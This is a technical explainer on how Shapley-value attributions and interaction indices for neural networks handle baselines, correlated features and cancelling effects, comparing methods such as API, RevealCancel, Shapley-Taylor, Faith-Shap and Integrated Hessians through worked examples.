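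Grouping a feature's values, like grouping features, can change attributions. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, kept a trained classifier fixed and replaced exact ages with age ranges. For one person in a US income data set, age fell from the most important feature to the fifth, and in some cases age moved by as many as 20 ranks. Merging racial categories could reduce the importance of race to nearly zero. These results are for attributions, not interactions, but both are computed from the same value function.

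### Correlated features

Masking features independently creates inputs that may never occur in the data. Sarpong and Commey consider the product x₁x₂ when x₁ and x₂ are always equal. The masked inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) are impossible in this case, and one cannot tell from real inputs whether the model multiplies the two features or squares one of them.

A conditional value function avoids impossible inputs by defining v(S) as the average output over the inputs that share the known values in S. Suppose the features are both 0 half the time and both 1 the other half. At (1, 1), the average is 0.5 when nothing is known and 1 once either feature is known. The interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0.5 = −0.5, whereas the baseline (0, 0) gave +1. The conditional interaction is negative because the features give redundant information about the output, even though the model combines them synergistically.

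Fumagalli and colleagues show that even a linear model, which has no interactions of its own, has a pair interaction under the conditional value function whenever its features are correlated. For f = x₁ + x₂ at (1, 1), with means of 0, variances of 1 and a correlation of ρ, the interaction is −2ρ. When they raised the correlation to 0.9 in a simulation with four features, all four had equally large individual effects under the conditional value function, including one that had no effect on the target. Correlation did not affect the results with a fixed baseline.

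Researchers disagree about which value function to use. Enouen and Liu prefer the conditional one because they think baseline masking overemphasizes the model's algebra at the expense of the data's statistics. The usual objection to the conditional value function is that it gives credit to features the model ignores. A fixed baseline seems better for claims about a network's own decision logic, since it cannot turn a correlation in the data into an interaction. But some of the interactions found with a fixed baseline may come from the network's response to inputs it would never receive in practice.

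### Ten blocks of an image

The August 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues involves most of these choices. For image classifiers, they masked blocks of an early layer's output instead of pixels. They divided that output into a 5 × 5 grid of blocks and selected the ten with the highest average activation as features. To mask a block, they replaced its values with a fixed baseline vector containing one number per channel. They never masked the other 15 blocks, and they used the log-odds of the correct class as the model's output.

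The "fully masked" input in this set-up therefore still contains 15 of the 25 blocks. In the example with A, B and C, leaving C permanently unmasked turns 3ABC into 3AB, and the formula becomes

v = A + 2B + AB

The third-order effect has disappeared, and the interaction between A and B has changed from −2 to 1. In the same way, each pair effect among the ten blocks is the sum of the effects of 32,768 sets, of orders 2 to 17, each made up of the pair and any selection of the 15 other blocks. Interactions that involve only the 15 fixed blocks do not appear, because they are part of v(none). The distortion is small if those blocks contribute little, but high activation does not guarantee that a block matters for the prediction.

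For language models, the researchers chose ten meaningful words or phrases by hand, some with several tokens, and masked them by replacing their embeddings with a baseline embedding. Any interaction between tokens within a phrase therefore counts as a first-order effect. For 3D point clouds of motorbikes, they used nine annotated parts as features and masked a part by moving all its points to the centre of the cloud.

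They also grouped image features differently in one test of whether the average output rises steadily and smoothly as more features are unmasked. They paired neighbouring blocks to get 13 features that cover the whole grid, which required 8,192 masked inputs per image. Using all 25 blocks would have required about 33.6 million. The study found few strong interactions and only partial cancellation with these choices, and other blocks, phrases or baselines might give different numbers.

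### Reporting the choices and testing them

These choices do not make the measurements wrong. Sarpong and Commey argue that every feature attribution relies on assumptions, and that results for different baselines are valid answers to different questions. With a baseline of (0, 0), the attribution measures what changes when both features go from 0 to 1, while with (1, 0) it measures the effect of the second feature alone. They propose a ten-item checklist for reporting such choices. The same argument applies to interactions, provided that researchers state the baseline, features and output when they report a finding about order. A claim about the network in general needs more evidence, because reporting a choice does not show that the result would hold under a different one.

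Several checks can help:

- *Other value functions.* Fumagalli and colleagues compute the same effects with a fixed baseline, with replacements drawn from the data regardless of the other features, and with conditional replacements. Agreement among the three suggests that correlation matters little.
- *A comparison with no change.* *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) freezes a random forest, groups ages into ranges and measures how far the attributions move. It also measures how far they move when nothing changes, since SHAP and LIME can give different results from run to run. A shift smaller than this is not evidence of anything.
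- *Changes of direction.* A feature that raises the output in one context and lowers it in another has an interaction that no increasing output scale can remove.
- *An additive model.* Enouen and Liu suggest training a model that adds up separate functions of single features. If it matches the network's accuracy or predictions, they consider SHAP generally trustworthy for that data set. In their bird-classification experiment, there was a large gap. Matching accuracy only shows that the task can be done without interactions, so matching the network's predictions is the stronger test.

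Repeating the image measurement with the other 15 blocks masked throughout would directly test how much the choice of what to leave visible matters. If the strong interactions kept their order and sign, that choice would matter much less.

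## How opposing effects cancel inside a single attribution score

The Shapley value is an average of marginal contributions, and it also equals a sum of interaction effects. Writing it as a sum shows which effects go into a score and where they offset each other.

### Sharing out each interaction

Suppose we unmask the features one at a time in a random order. The effect I(S) appears in the output when the last member of S arrives, and that member receives the whole effect as credit. Each of the |S| members is equally likely to arrive last, so each receives I(S)/|S| on average. Adding up these shares for feature i gives

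φ(i) = Σ I(S) / |S|, over all sets S that contain i

*Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition* (2023) proves this by rearranging the usual weighted sum. In the example v = A + 2B − 2AB + 3ABC, the shares are:

| Feature | Own effect | Share of −2AB | Share of 3ABC | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 0 | none | 1 | 1 |

If C stays masked, the last effect disappears and v = A + 2B − 2AB. B now gets 2 − 2/2 = 1, and A gets 1 − 2/2 = 0, even though A does affect the output. A adds 1 when B is absent and subtracts 1 when B is already there. The two cases are equally likely in a random order, so A's effects average to 0.

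In the earlier "not good" example, the two effects of "good" nearly cancel. "Good" changed the score by −2 when it appeared alone and by +1.5 after "not", so its Shapley value is (−2 + 1.5)/2 = −0.25, although it moves the output by at least 1.5 in both cases.

OR interactions follow the same rule, except that the first member to arrive gets the credit. The mixed model from earlier, −A + 2(A or B) + 3ABC, therefore gives the same Shapley values as the AND model. B's shares are +1 and +1 in the mixed model, but +2, −1 and +1 in the AND model. The amount of cancellation among interaction effects thus depends partly on how we write the function. A's marginal contributions when C is masked are 1 and −1 however we write it.

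Other attribution methods weight the same effects differently, as *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (Deng, Zou et al., 2023) shows for fourteen methods. In one example, a network recognizes a study room by computing 3 × book + 2 × desk × lamp × book, where each object is either present (1) or absent (0). The Shapley value of the book is 3 + 2/3. Masking the book while leaving everything else in place gives it 3 + 2 = 5, because this method credits each member with the whole interaction.

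Different weights can put the zeros on different features. In the example with C masked, masking one feature at a time gives A a score of 1 − 2 = −1 and B a score of 2 − 2 = 0, so now B looks unused. Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradient along a straight path from the baseline to the input, gives A a score of zero again. If the formula also holds for values between masked and unmasked, the gradient for A falls steadily from 1 to −1 along the path, averaging zero.

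Deng and colleagues propose three principles for a faithful attribution. A feature should receive all of its own effect, only the members of an interaction should receive any of its effect, and their shares should add up to the whole effect. The Shapley value satisfies all three, yet A still gets zero, because the principles govern how to divide each effect and the cancellation happens afterwards, when adding a feature's shares together.

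### What a score of zero means

A feature that never changes the output has a Shapley value of zero. In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) point out that a feature with a Shapley value of zero can still change the output. They examine what one can conclude from a score of zero under each importance method, and they distinguish several meanings of "irrelevant": a feature may be absent from the model's formula, add no information beyond the other features, leave the prediction error unchanged when removed, or have no causal effect.

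Their argument about cancellation uses a version of the Shapley value in which v(S) is the model's average output after an intervention sets the features in S to their actual values. Adding a feature can raise this average for some sets and lower it for others, so the feature's Shapley value, a weighted average of these changes, can be zero even when the individual changes are not. They make the same point about Integrated Gradients, where positive and negative gradients along the path can cancel.

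They present this as a limit on what can be inferred from a zero score, and they do not claim such cancellation is common in practice. They know of no general condition in the literature on these causal Shapley values that would rule it out. How often it happens in trained networks is an empirical question.

A score of zero shows that a feature has no effect if the feature never lowers the output, whichever other features are present. None of its marginal contributions is then negative, so they can average zero only if each one is zero. Raskutti and colleagues note that a value function based on the lowest achievable prediction error has this property, because an extra feature cannot make the best possible predictor worse. A network's output for a single input is not guaranteed to have it.

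If A in the example marked a person's sex, an audit that checks for non-zero attributions would pass the model on this input, even though the model raises the score of people with A in one situation and lowers it in another.

Averaging can also make a redundant feature look important. Raskutti and colleagues consider a chain in which X₁ influences X₂, X₂ influences X₃, and X₃ influences the outcome. Once X₃ is known, X₁ adds nothing to the prediction. A Shapley value based on prediction error still gives X₁ a positive score, because X₁ helps when X₂ and X₃ are missing.

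The MinShap method avoids this by scoring each feature by its smallest marginal contribution instead of its average one. In simulations with known formulas, it correctly gave no importance to the earlier links of such chains. But it can also give zero to features that matter. When the outcome depended only on products of pairs of features, every feature scored zero, because neither feature in a pair predicts anything by itself.

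### Redundancy and saturation

A's contributions cancel because they change sign. A negative interaction can also shrink a score without a sign change, when several features are redundant or the output is near its maximum. Chang, Lee and Choi (2025) argue in *Rethinking Shapley Value for Negative Interactions in Non-Convex Games* that this shrinkage makes Shapley values too low for important features. They work at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology, independently of the Shanghai group.

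Their example of redundancy has eight features, each either 0 or 1:

f = max(x₁, x₂, x₃, 4x₄) + max(6x₅, 6x₆, 6x₇, 7x₈)

Feature 4 has a higher Shapley value than feature 8, 3.25 against 2.5, even though feature 8 can produce 7 and feature 4 can produce only 4. OR interactions make the calculation short. The second maximum is 6 if at least one of its four features is present, plus 1 if feature 8 is present. Feature 8 gets a quarter of the 6 and all of the 1, so its value is 6/4 + 1 = 2.5. The first maximum is 1 if at least one of its four features is present, plus 3 if feature 4 is present, so feature 4 gets 1/4 + 3 = 3.25.

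With AND interactions, the same 2.5 is the sum of much larger numbers. Feature 8 has an effect of 7 by itself, and its shares of the pairs, triples and set of four total −9, +6 and −1.5 respectively. So AND effects can cancel a great deal even though feature 8 never lowers the output.

Their second example shows saturation. It uses the sigmoid function σ, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1:

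f = 10σ(7x₁ + 6x₂) + 10σ(2x₃ + 0.1x₄)

Feature 1 has a weight of 7 and feature 3 a weight of 2, but their Shapley values are 2.51 and 3.73. Features 1 and 2 share a sigmoid, and either one alone nearly saturates it, so the other adds very little. Feature 4 alone leaves the sigmoid it shares with feature 3 well below its maximum, so feature 3 can still raise it substantially.

The table compares the Shapley value with the contribution each feature makes when it arrives first and when it arrives last:

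| Feature | Arrives first | Arrives last | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (maximum) | 7 | 1 | 2.50 |
| 4 (maximum) | 4 | 3 | 3.25 |
| 1 (sigmoid) | 4.99 | 0.02 | 2.51 |
| 3 (sigmoid) | 3.81 | 3.66 | 3.73 |

Whether these scores are too low depends on what they are meant to measure. Chang and colleagues think a score should reflect a feature's potential to raise the output, and by that standard feature 8 should rank above feature 4. But masking feature 8 in the complete input lowers the output by only 1, while masking feature 4 lowers it by 3. Someone who wants to know which feature's removal would lower the prediction most would rank feature 4 higher, as the Shapley value does.

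Chang and colleagues trace the problem to efficiency, the requirement that the scores add up to the change in output. In game theory, a game is convex if a player's contribution never falls as the group grows. They prove that a game is convex exactly when no pair of players has a negative interaction in any context. Everyone benefits from joining in a convex game, so it makes sense to divide the full group's payoff among all the players. When features are redundant, the full group has unnecessary members, but the scores must still add up to the same total, so each feature's share falls as more copies join. If any one of 100 identical features is enough to produce an output of 1, each gets a score of 0.01.

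Networks contain operations of both kinds. Chang and colleagues mention max pooling, in which an image network keeps only the largest of several neighbouring values, and the attention mechanism of language models, which uses weights from a saturating function. They infer that similar problems will occur in these networks. This is plausible, but the presence of a maximum inside a network does not show how large the effect on its output is.

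Measuring the output before the final activation function partly solves saturation. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, give the example of a sigmoid applied to x₁ + x₂. If x₁ is 50 and x₂ is 0, their contributions are 0.5 and 0. If both are 100, each contributes 0.25, so the contribution of x₁ halves even though its value has doubled. They therefore compute contributions to the sum that goes into the sigmoid. This removes saturation at the last step but not in earlier layers.

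### RevealCancel

The same 2017 paper introduced DeepLIFT, an early attempt to handle cancellation directly. DeepLIFT compares each unit's activity with its activity on a reference input, the baseline. It then passes the difference in output backwards, layer by layer, until each input feature has a score. The scores add up to the total difference.

Shrikumar and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small network that computes the smaller of two inputs, min(i₁, i₂). It does this in three steps:

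- h₁ = i₁ − i₂
- h₂ = max(0, h₁)
- output = i₁ − h₂

When i₁ = 3 and i₂ = 2, with both references at 0, h₁ and h₂ are both 1 and the output is 2. The contributions to h₁ are 3 from i₁ and −2 from i₂. DeepLIFT's simpler Rescale rule multiplies both by the change in h₂ divided by the change in h₁. This ratio is 1, so they stay at 3 and −2. The output is i₁ − h₂, so i₁ gets a score of 3 − 3 = 0 and i₂ gets a score of 2. The first input appears irrelevant, although setting it to 0 would reduce the output to 0. Integrated Gradients gives the same scores because the gradient for the larger input is zero along the whole path.

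The RevealCancel rule treats the positive and negative contributions to h₁ as two separate players. It measures the effect of each on h₂ twice, once without the other and once with the other already there, and takes the average:

- The positive part, 3, raises h₂ from 0 to 3 on its own. After the negative part, it raises h₂ from 0 to 1. The average is 2.
- The negative part, −2, has no effect on its own because h₂ cannot go below 0. After the positive part, it lowers h₂ from 3 to 1. The average is −1.

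The first input now gets 3 − 2 = 1 and the second gets 1, so each receives half of the output.

These are also the exact Shapley values, since neither input produces any output alone and together they produce 2. Shrikumar and colleagues present RevealCancel as a better approximation of the Shapley value. RevealCancel therefore corrects a false zero caused by the shortcut of passing scores backwards, but an exact Shapley value can also be zero. For example, if v = A + 2B − 2AB, a perfect approximation would still give A a score of zero.

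The researchers tested the RevealCancel rule on a network that recognizes handwritten digits. They used each method's scores to choose up to 20% of the pixels to erase, trying to turn one digit into another. RevealCancel did this better than the other methods that pass scores backwards, and replacing it with Rescale made the results worse.

A second test used artificial DNA sequences that contained short patterns called motifs. One of the network's tasks was to detect whether the motifs GATA1 and TAL1 were both present, which is an AND interaction. On this task, Integrated Gradients, gradient times input, and Rescale sometimes gave strong matches to TAL1 a total score of zero or less even when both motifs were present, but RevealCancel never did.

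RevealCancel was also noisier. If a unit stays inactive because its input is below a threshold, the positive and negative parts of that input may be just noise, but RevealCancel can still assign them scores. In the DNA test, the researchers got cleaner results by using Rescale in the early layers and RevealCancel only in the later, fully connected layer. They did not resolve how best to handle maximum operations, which cause the redundancy in the eight-feature example.

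### Splitting words into coalitions

*Interpreting Multivariate Shapley Interactions in DNNs* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2020) looks for cancellation within a group of words instead of correcting individual scores. The paper is from the Shanghai group and appeared at AAAI in 2021.

A group of words can be treated as a single feature with its own Shapley value. The group's total interaction is this value minus the sum of each word's Shapley value when the rest of the group is masked. For a group of m words, this total adds up 2^m − m − 1 effects, each involving two or more words, and effects of opposite sign cancel.

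A sentence with four words shows how the method separates them. Suppose no word has an effect by itself, words 1 and 2 have an interaction of +2, words 3 and 4 also have +2, and words 2 and 3 have −3. The total is 1, which suggests that little is going on. The method tries different ways of cutting the group into smaller coalitions and adds up the Shapley values of the coalitions:

| Coalitions | Sum |
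|---|---|
| all four together | 1 |
| 1–2 and 3–4 | 4 |
| 1, 2–3 and 4 | −3 |
| four single words | 0 |

The best split keeps the two positive pairs together and separates words 2 and 3, for a sum of 4. The worst split keeps only the negative pair together, for a sum of −3. The method measures how strongly the words interact by the difference between these sums, 7, which here equals the sum of the absolute effects.

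The difference between the best and worst splits does not always equal the absolute sum of the interactions. In the example with A, B and C, the interactions are −2 for AB and +3 for ABC, and their absolute sum is 5. The +3 counts only if all three features are in one coalition, which then also includes the −2, so the best split yields 1. The worst yields −2, and the difference is only 3. The method works well when positive and negative effects belong to different words, and less well when one set of words contains the other.

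Even with coalitions limited to neighbouring words, there are 2^(m−1) possible splits. Zhang and colleagues therefore learn, for each pair of neighbours, a probability that they belong together. They draw random splits from these probabilities, estimate the coalitions' Shapley values by sampling, and adjust the probabilities to raise the sum. They repeat the procedure to find the lowest sum.

Zhang and colleagues tested the splits on three sets of 10,000 artificial formulas whose correct groups were known. Their method was right in 99.9% to 100% of cases, compared with about 50% for random grouping. But a much simpler method, which merged any words with a positive pair interaction, reached 99.6% to 100%. The formulas were evidently too easy to show whether learning the split is worth the extra work.

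BERT, a pretrained language model, wrongly classified a film review as negative when it called the film "morose and humorless" but praised its approach to creepiness. The split with the highest sum grouped "humorless horror movie", which supported the wrong answer, while the split with the lowest sum grouped the words of praise, which supported the right one. The splits therefore help show the evidence on both sides of a prediction. However, the method does not give each word a new score, so a word with a Shapley value of zero keeps that value.

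### Aggregated Positive Interactions

Chang and colleagues do replace the score. They first rewrite the Shapley value as a feature's effect on its own plus its interactions with the features that arrive before it. With Δ(i, j, T) as the interaction of i and j when the features in T are present, the formula is

φ(i) = v(i) − v(none) + Σ w(t) × Δ(i, j, T), with w(t) = 1 / [n × (n − 1 choose t)]

The sum runs over every other feature j and every set T that contains neither i nor j, and t is the number of features in T. The weight w(t) is the probability that the features before j are exactly those in T and that i comes after j. For A in the example with C masked, the formula gives 1 + ½ × (−2) = 0, as before.

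Their method, Aggregated Positive Interactions (API), computes the Shapley value with every negative Δ replaced by zero, so A gets 1 and B gets 2. If no interaction is negative, API equals the Shapley value.

In the eight-feature example, API gives 7 to feature 8 and 4 to feature 4. In the sigmoid example, it gives 4.99 to feature 1 and 3.81 to feature 3. These scores match the "arrives first" column of the table above. All interactions in these two functions are zero or negative, so API discards them and counts only the effect each feature has alone. Unmasking each feature once, by itself, would give the same scores. API differs from that method only when there are positive interactions to add.

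Calculating every interaction in a large network would take too long, so Chang and colleagues use gradients:

1. Give each feature its effect on its own as a starting score, and compute the gradient of the output at the fully masked input.
2. Draw a random order, unmask the first feature and compute the gradient again.
3. For each feature that is still masked, multiply the change in its gradient by the difference between its actual value and its baseline value. The product estimates its interaction with the feature just unmasked.
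4. Set negative estimates to zero and add the others to the scores.
5. Continue to the end of the order, repeat with other orders, and average the added amounts.

A single gradient calculation covers all the remaining features. On an image classifier, 30 orders were enough for stable results and took about three minutes on one graphics processor.

The gradient estimate can be poor where the output saturates. In the sigmoid example, the interaction between features 1 and 2 is about −5, but the estimate is about −17. This doesn't affect API here, because it discards the interaction value in both cases. With the estimate, however, the Shapley value for feature 1 would be −3.7 instead of 2.51. If the approximate Shapley values that Chang and colleagues use for comparison rely on the same estimate, some of their apparent faults may come from the approximation.

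### How API performed

The researchers tested API on two image classifiers, VGG19 and ResNet50, and on a BERT model that classifies film reviews. They divided each image into 400 patches.

On VGG19, adding up all interactions spread the attribution scores widely over the image. When only positive interactions were added up, the high scores fell on recognizable parts, such as a red panda's face and paws or a sports car's windows and wheels. The positive-only maps are easier to read, but the parts a person considers important may differ from those the network uses.

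Chang and colleagues compared API on ResNet50 with Integrated Gradients and with KernelSHAP, a standard way to estimate Shapley values from sampled masked inputs. They measured the class score in two tests, one with only the 30% highest-ranked patches inserted and the other with the 30% lowest-ranked patches removed. API generally did well, but KernelSHAP sometimes did better. They suggest that API's gradient approximation may be the reason, and add that KernelSHAP still assigned scores to irrelevant areas. The effect of the approximation would be easy to check on a small network where one can compute every interaction exactly.

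The main numerical result concerns how many patches a method needs to reproduce the prediction. The researchers inserted patches from the highest score to the lowest until the predicted class probabilities were almost the same as for the full image:

| Method | Average number of patches, out of 400 | Reduction with API |
|---|---|---|
| API | 203 | |
| KernelSHAP | 272 | 25% |
| Approximate Shapley value | 282 | 28% |
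| Integrated Gradients | 343 | 41% |

Chang and colleagues summarize this as 30% lower complexity on average. Against the best competitor, the reduction is 25%, and API still needs half of the image. The result shows that API ranks useful patches near the top, but not whether the size of each score is right, since any scores that put the patches in the same order would produce the same result.

For BERT, they highlighted the top-scoring 20% of words. In a negative review, the approximate Shapley value highlighted only "hardly be", while API highlighted "can hardly be taken seriously on any level". In a positive review, API highlighted "i really liked this movie", while the approximate Shapley value missed several of these words. Both examples fit the idea that redundant words lower each other's scores, but two examples are too few to show how often API gives the better explanation.

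### What discarding negative interactions costs

API scores do not add up to the output. In the example with C masked, A and B get scores of 1 and 2, a total of 3, while the output is 1. For the second maximum in the eight-feature example, the scores are 6, 6, 6 and 7, a total of 25 for an output of 7. Chang and colleagues accept this. They argue that a fixed total forces important features to share too little credit, so a method for non-convex games should not require one. This is reasonable if the scores only serve to rank features, but one cannot read them as parts of the prediction.

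API also gives up linearity, because setting negative numbers to zero treats the two signs differently. The practical consequence is that the explanation can change when one reverses the output. "Not good" shows how serious this can be. The table uses the earlier numbers, first with an output that measures how negative the review is and then with the signs reversed:

| | Shapley, negative scale | API, negative scale | Shapley, positive scale | API, positive scale |
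|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 2 |
| not | 2.25 | 2.25 | −2.25 | −0.5 |
| Sum of scores | 2 | 2 | −2 | 1.5 |
| Change in output | 2 | 2 | −2 | −2 |

On the negative scale, the interaction is +3.5 and API agrees with the Shapley value. On the positive scale, the interaction is −3.5 and API removes it, which discards the negation. "Good" then gets 2 and "not" gets only −0.5, as if the phrase were praise, although the network's output for it is clearly negative.

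Chang and colleagues justify the removal by saying that negative interactions in these models mostly reflect redundancy or saturation. That explanation fits synonyms such as "dull" and "tedious", which have effects in the same direction, but in "not good", the word "not" reverses the effect of "good". Both pairs have a negative interaction on the relevant scale, so API treats them alike.

They recognize that removing all negative interactions could misrepresent some features in tasks where a fall in the output is meaningful in itself, such as regression, and they say the choice should depend on the task. They also tried softer versions that reduce negative interactions instead of removing them. The "not good" example suggests that the warning also applies to classification when we want to know what counted against a class.

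API can also give misleading zeros. Chang and colleagues claim that a zero from API means a feature cannot raise the output, but they limit the claim to cases where no feature has an effect on its own. Reversing the example with C masked gives v = −A − 2B + 2AB, where A lowers the output by 1 on its own and raises it by 1 when B is present. A's API score is −1 + ½ × 2 = 0, the same as its Shapley value, because its negative effect on its own cancels its half of the positive interaction.

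A simpler option is to keep the Shapley value but report its positive and negative parts separately. For each feature, the rises it causes are averaged over all orders, and so are the falls. A then has +0.5 and −0.5 instead of 0, whereas an unused feature has 0 and 0. The two parts still add up to the Shapley value, and reversing the sign of the output swaps them and their signs. They require no extra computation if one already samples random orders. Separating the parts would not reveal redundancy, since feature 8 never lowers the output and would have only +2.5. One would also need its contributions when it arrives first and last, which are 7 and 1. To see that B causes A's change of sign, one needs a score for the pair, such as an interaction index.

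## What interaction scores limited to low orders keep and lose

An interaction index scores every group of features up to a chosen order and must either leave out the effects of larger groups or divide them among the groups it scores. In the full example, v = A + 2B − 2AB + 3ABC, an index that stops at pairs must either leave out the three-way effect of 3 or divide it among the single features and pairs.

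### Why explanations stop at pairs or triples

Twenty features form 190 pairs, 1,140 groups of three and more than a million groups in all, which is too many to read. Stopping at pairs shortens the list but barely reduces the work of calculating scores exactly. In the indices below, a pair's score averages its interaction over every possible context, which requires the outputs for all 2ⁿ masked versions of an input with n features. Sampling reduces the work but can still be slow. Janizek and colleagues estimated that one such index, even with only 200 samples, would take about 1,000 hours to score all pairs among 500 features for 1,000 inputs.

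Dhamdhere and colleagues first pick out the features with high attributions and then calculate interactions among those alone. This shortcut can drop a feature whose effects cancel. In the example with C masked, it would discard A, whose Shapley value is 0, and so miss the interaction between A and B.

High orders are also hard to estimate when each output is an average over random replacement values. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, tested this with ten features and a checkerboard function, whose only effect involves a known number of features, using between 100 and 1,000,000 samples per output. With enough samples, they could measure a three-way effect precisely, but they could only detect a seven-way effect. Too few samples produced spurious lower-order effects. A fixed baseline avoids this sampling error but does not reduce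 the number of feature groups.

### Four indices

The *Shapley interaction index* (SII) treats a group S as a single player that joins the other features in a random order. It averages the interaction within S over the sets of features that arrive before it. In terms of interaction effects,

SII(S) = Σ I(T) / (|T| − |S| + 1), over all sets T that contain S

The effect of T counts only if the rest of T is already present, so S has to arrive last among |T| − |S| + 1 players. This gives AB a score of −2 + 3/2 = −0.5, as before, and AC and BC scores of 1.5 each. Single features get their Shapley values, which already add up to the output of 4. Adding the pair scores raises the total to 6.5, so the scores together do not sum to the output.

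*k-SII*, which Bordt and von Luxburg introduced as n-Shapley values, corrects this by keeping the SII scores of the highest-order groups and adjusting those of smaller groups so that all the scores add up to the output. At order 2, each single feature gets its Shapley value minus half the sum of its pair scores, so C gets 1 − ½ × (1.5 + 1.5) = −0.5. At order 3, each pair loses half of the three-way score and each single feature gains a sixth of it, which restores the example's original coefficients.

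*Shapley-Taylor*, the index that Dhamdhere and colleagues proposed, leaves every group below the highest order k with its own effect I(S). A group of exactly k features gets

ST(S) = Σ I(T) / (|T| choose k), over all sets T that contain S

When features are added in a random order, the whole effect of T goes to the last k of its members to be added. Each of the three pairs in ABC is equally likely to come last, so each gets 1 on average. AB's total is therefore −2 + 1 = −1.

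*Faith-Shap* treats the task as curve fitting. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, look for the scores that best predict v(S) when one adds up the scores of all groups inside S. The fit has to be exact for the fully masked and the full input. For the other masked inputs it minimizes the squared error, with a weight for each set of s features proportional to

(n − 1) / [(n choose s) × s × (n − s)]

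They prove that this is the only index based on such a fit that meets the four Shapley requirements, extended to groups. Under their general formula at order 2, a set T of t features, with t at least 3, adds 6 / (t(t + 1)) of its effect to each of its pairs and −2(t − 2) / (t(t + 1)) to each of its single features. For ABC, these shares are 1/2 and −1/6, so its effect of 3 adds 1.5 to each pair and −0.5 to each single feature.

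| Group | Effect I | SII | k-SII | Shapley-Taylor | Faith-Shap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| C | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| AB | −2 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |
| AC | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| BC | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| ABC | 3 | | | | |
| Sum | 4 | 6.5 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

All four indices show C interacting with A and with B, although C adds nothing until both are present. They also understate how redundant A and B are when C is absent. k-SII and Faith-Shap give C an individual score of −0.5, although C never lowers the output. This score corrects for the pair scores, which are too high when only one of A and B is present, so it is not evidence against the prediction.

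### How larger effects leak into the scores

k-SII and Faith-Shap agree here only because no effect involves more than three features. The next table shows what a single effect of 1 among t features adds to each of its pairs and each of its single features at order 2:

| t | k-SII, pair | k-SII, single | Shapley-Taylor, pair | Shapley-Taylor, single | Faith-Shap, pair | Faith-Shap, single |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
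| 3 | 0.50 | −0.17 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.50 | −0.17 |
| 4 | 0.33 | −0.25 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.30 | −0.20 |
| 10 | 0.11 | −0.40 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.05 | −0.15 |

When a function's only effect is an interaction of size 1 among ten features, the 45 pair scores of k-SII add up to +5 and the ten single-feature scores to −4. The function has no negative effect, so all of this cancellation comes from the index. It grows with the number of interacting features, t, because the pair scores always add up to t/2. Faith-Shap's pair scores add up to 2.45 in the same case, and their sum never exceeds 3 however large t is. Shapley-Taylor's pair scores add up to 1, with no cancellation.

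That may seem to settle the matter in favour of Shapley-Taylor, but its scores predict the outputs for masked inputs less well. Adding up the order-2 scores of the example gives:

| Features left unmasked | True output | Shapley-Taylor | k-SII and Faith-Shap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| C | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| A, B | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| A, C | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| B, C | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |
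| A, B, C | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Shapley-Taylor is exact for single features and off by 1 for every pair, while the other two are off by 0.5 in all six cases. The squared errors add up to 3 for Shapley-Taylor and 1.5 for each of the other two.

Tsai and colleagues give an example where the difference matters more. Eleven people work on a task that needs at least two of them. Each person adds 1 to the payoff, and friction within each pair subtracts 0.2. The payoff rises to 3 for a team of five or six and falls back to 0 for all eleven. Shapley-Taylor at order 2 gives every person and every pair a score of zero, because one person alone achieves nothing and the payoff left to divide among the pairs is also zero. Faith-Shap gives each person 0.95 and each pair −0.19, close to the 1 and −0.2 used to define the payoff. Tsai and colleagues chose the example to favour their own index, and zero is correct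 for one person working alone, but scoring everything zero is still a serious failure when the payoff reaches 3.

Bordt and von Luxburg prove that if a network has no effects above order n, then k-SII, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap of order n all equal the underlying effects I(S), provided that replacement values for masked features do not depend on the remaining features. So if two of these indices differ at the same order, the network must have interactions of a higher order. Agreement does not rule out such interactions, since k-SII and Faith-Shap agree in the example despite them. It is safer to add up the scores for some masked inputs and compare the totals with the network's actual outputs.

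### Integrated Hessians and Archipelago

Integrated Hessians, the gradient method that Janizek and colleagues used on "this movie was not bad", avoids the sum over contexts. Integrated Gradients gives each feature a score, and this score is itself a function of the input. Applying Integrated Gradients a second time shows how much feature j contributed to the score of feature i. For two different features, the result is

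Γ(i, j) = (x_i − b_i)(x_j − b_j) × ∫∫ αβ × f_ij(b + αβ(x − b)) dα dβ

where x is the input, b the baseline, f_ij the second derivative of the output with respect to both features, and α and β run from 0 to 1. A feature's own effect is its Integrated Gradients score minus all its Γ values with other features. The entries, with each pair counted in both directions, add up to the change in output.

There is no entry for three features, so effects involving three or more features have to go into pairs and single features. If the example's formula also holds between masked and unmasked values, 3ABC adds 2/3 to each pair and 1/3 to each single feature. C therefore gets 1/3, although it has no effect alone. The pair effect −2AB is also split, with half going to AB and a quarter each to A and B. The final scores are 5/6 for A, 11/6 for B, 1/3 for C, −1/3 for AB, and 2/3 each for AC and BC.

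The method also needs second derivatives, which are zero almost everywhere in networks built from ReLU units (which output max(0, z) for an input z). Janizek and colleagues therefore replace each ReLU with a smooth approximation, without retraining the network. In their simulated tests, the method found strong interactions faster than most of the other methods tested, but the simulated labels were sums of pair interactions, so the tests did not measure how well it detects interactions among three or more features.

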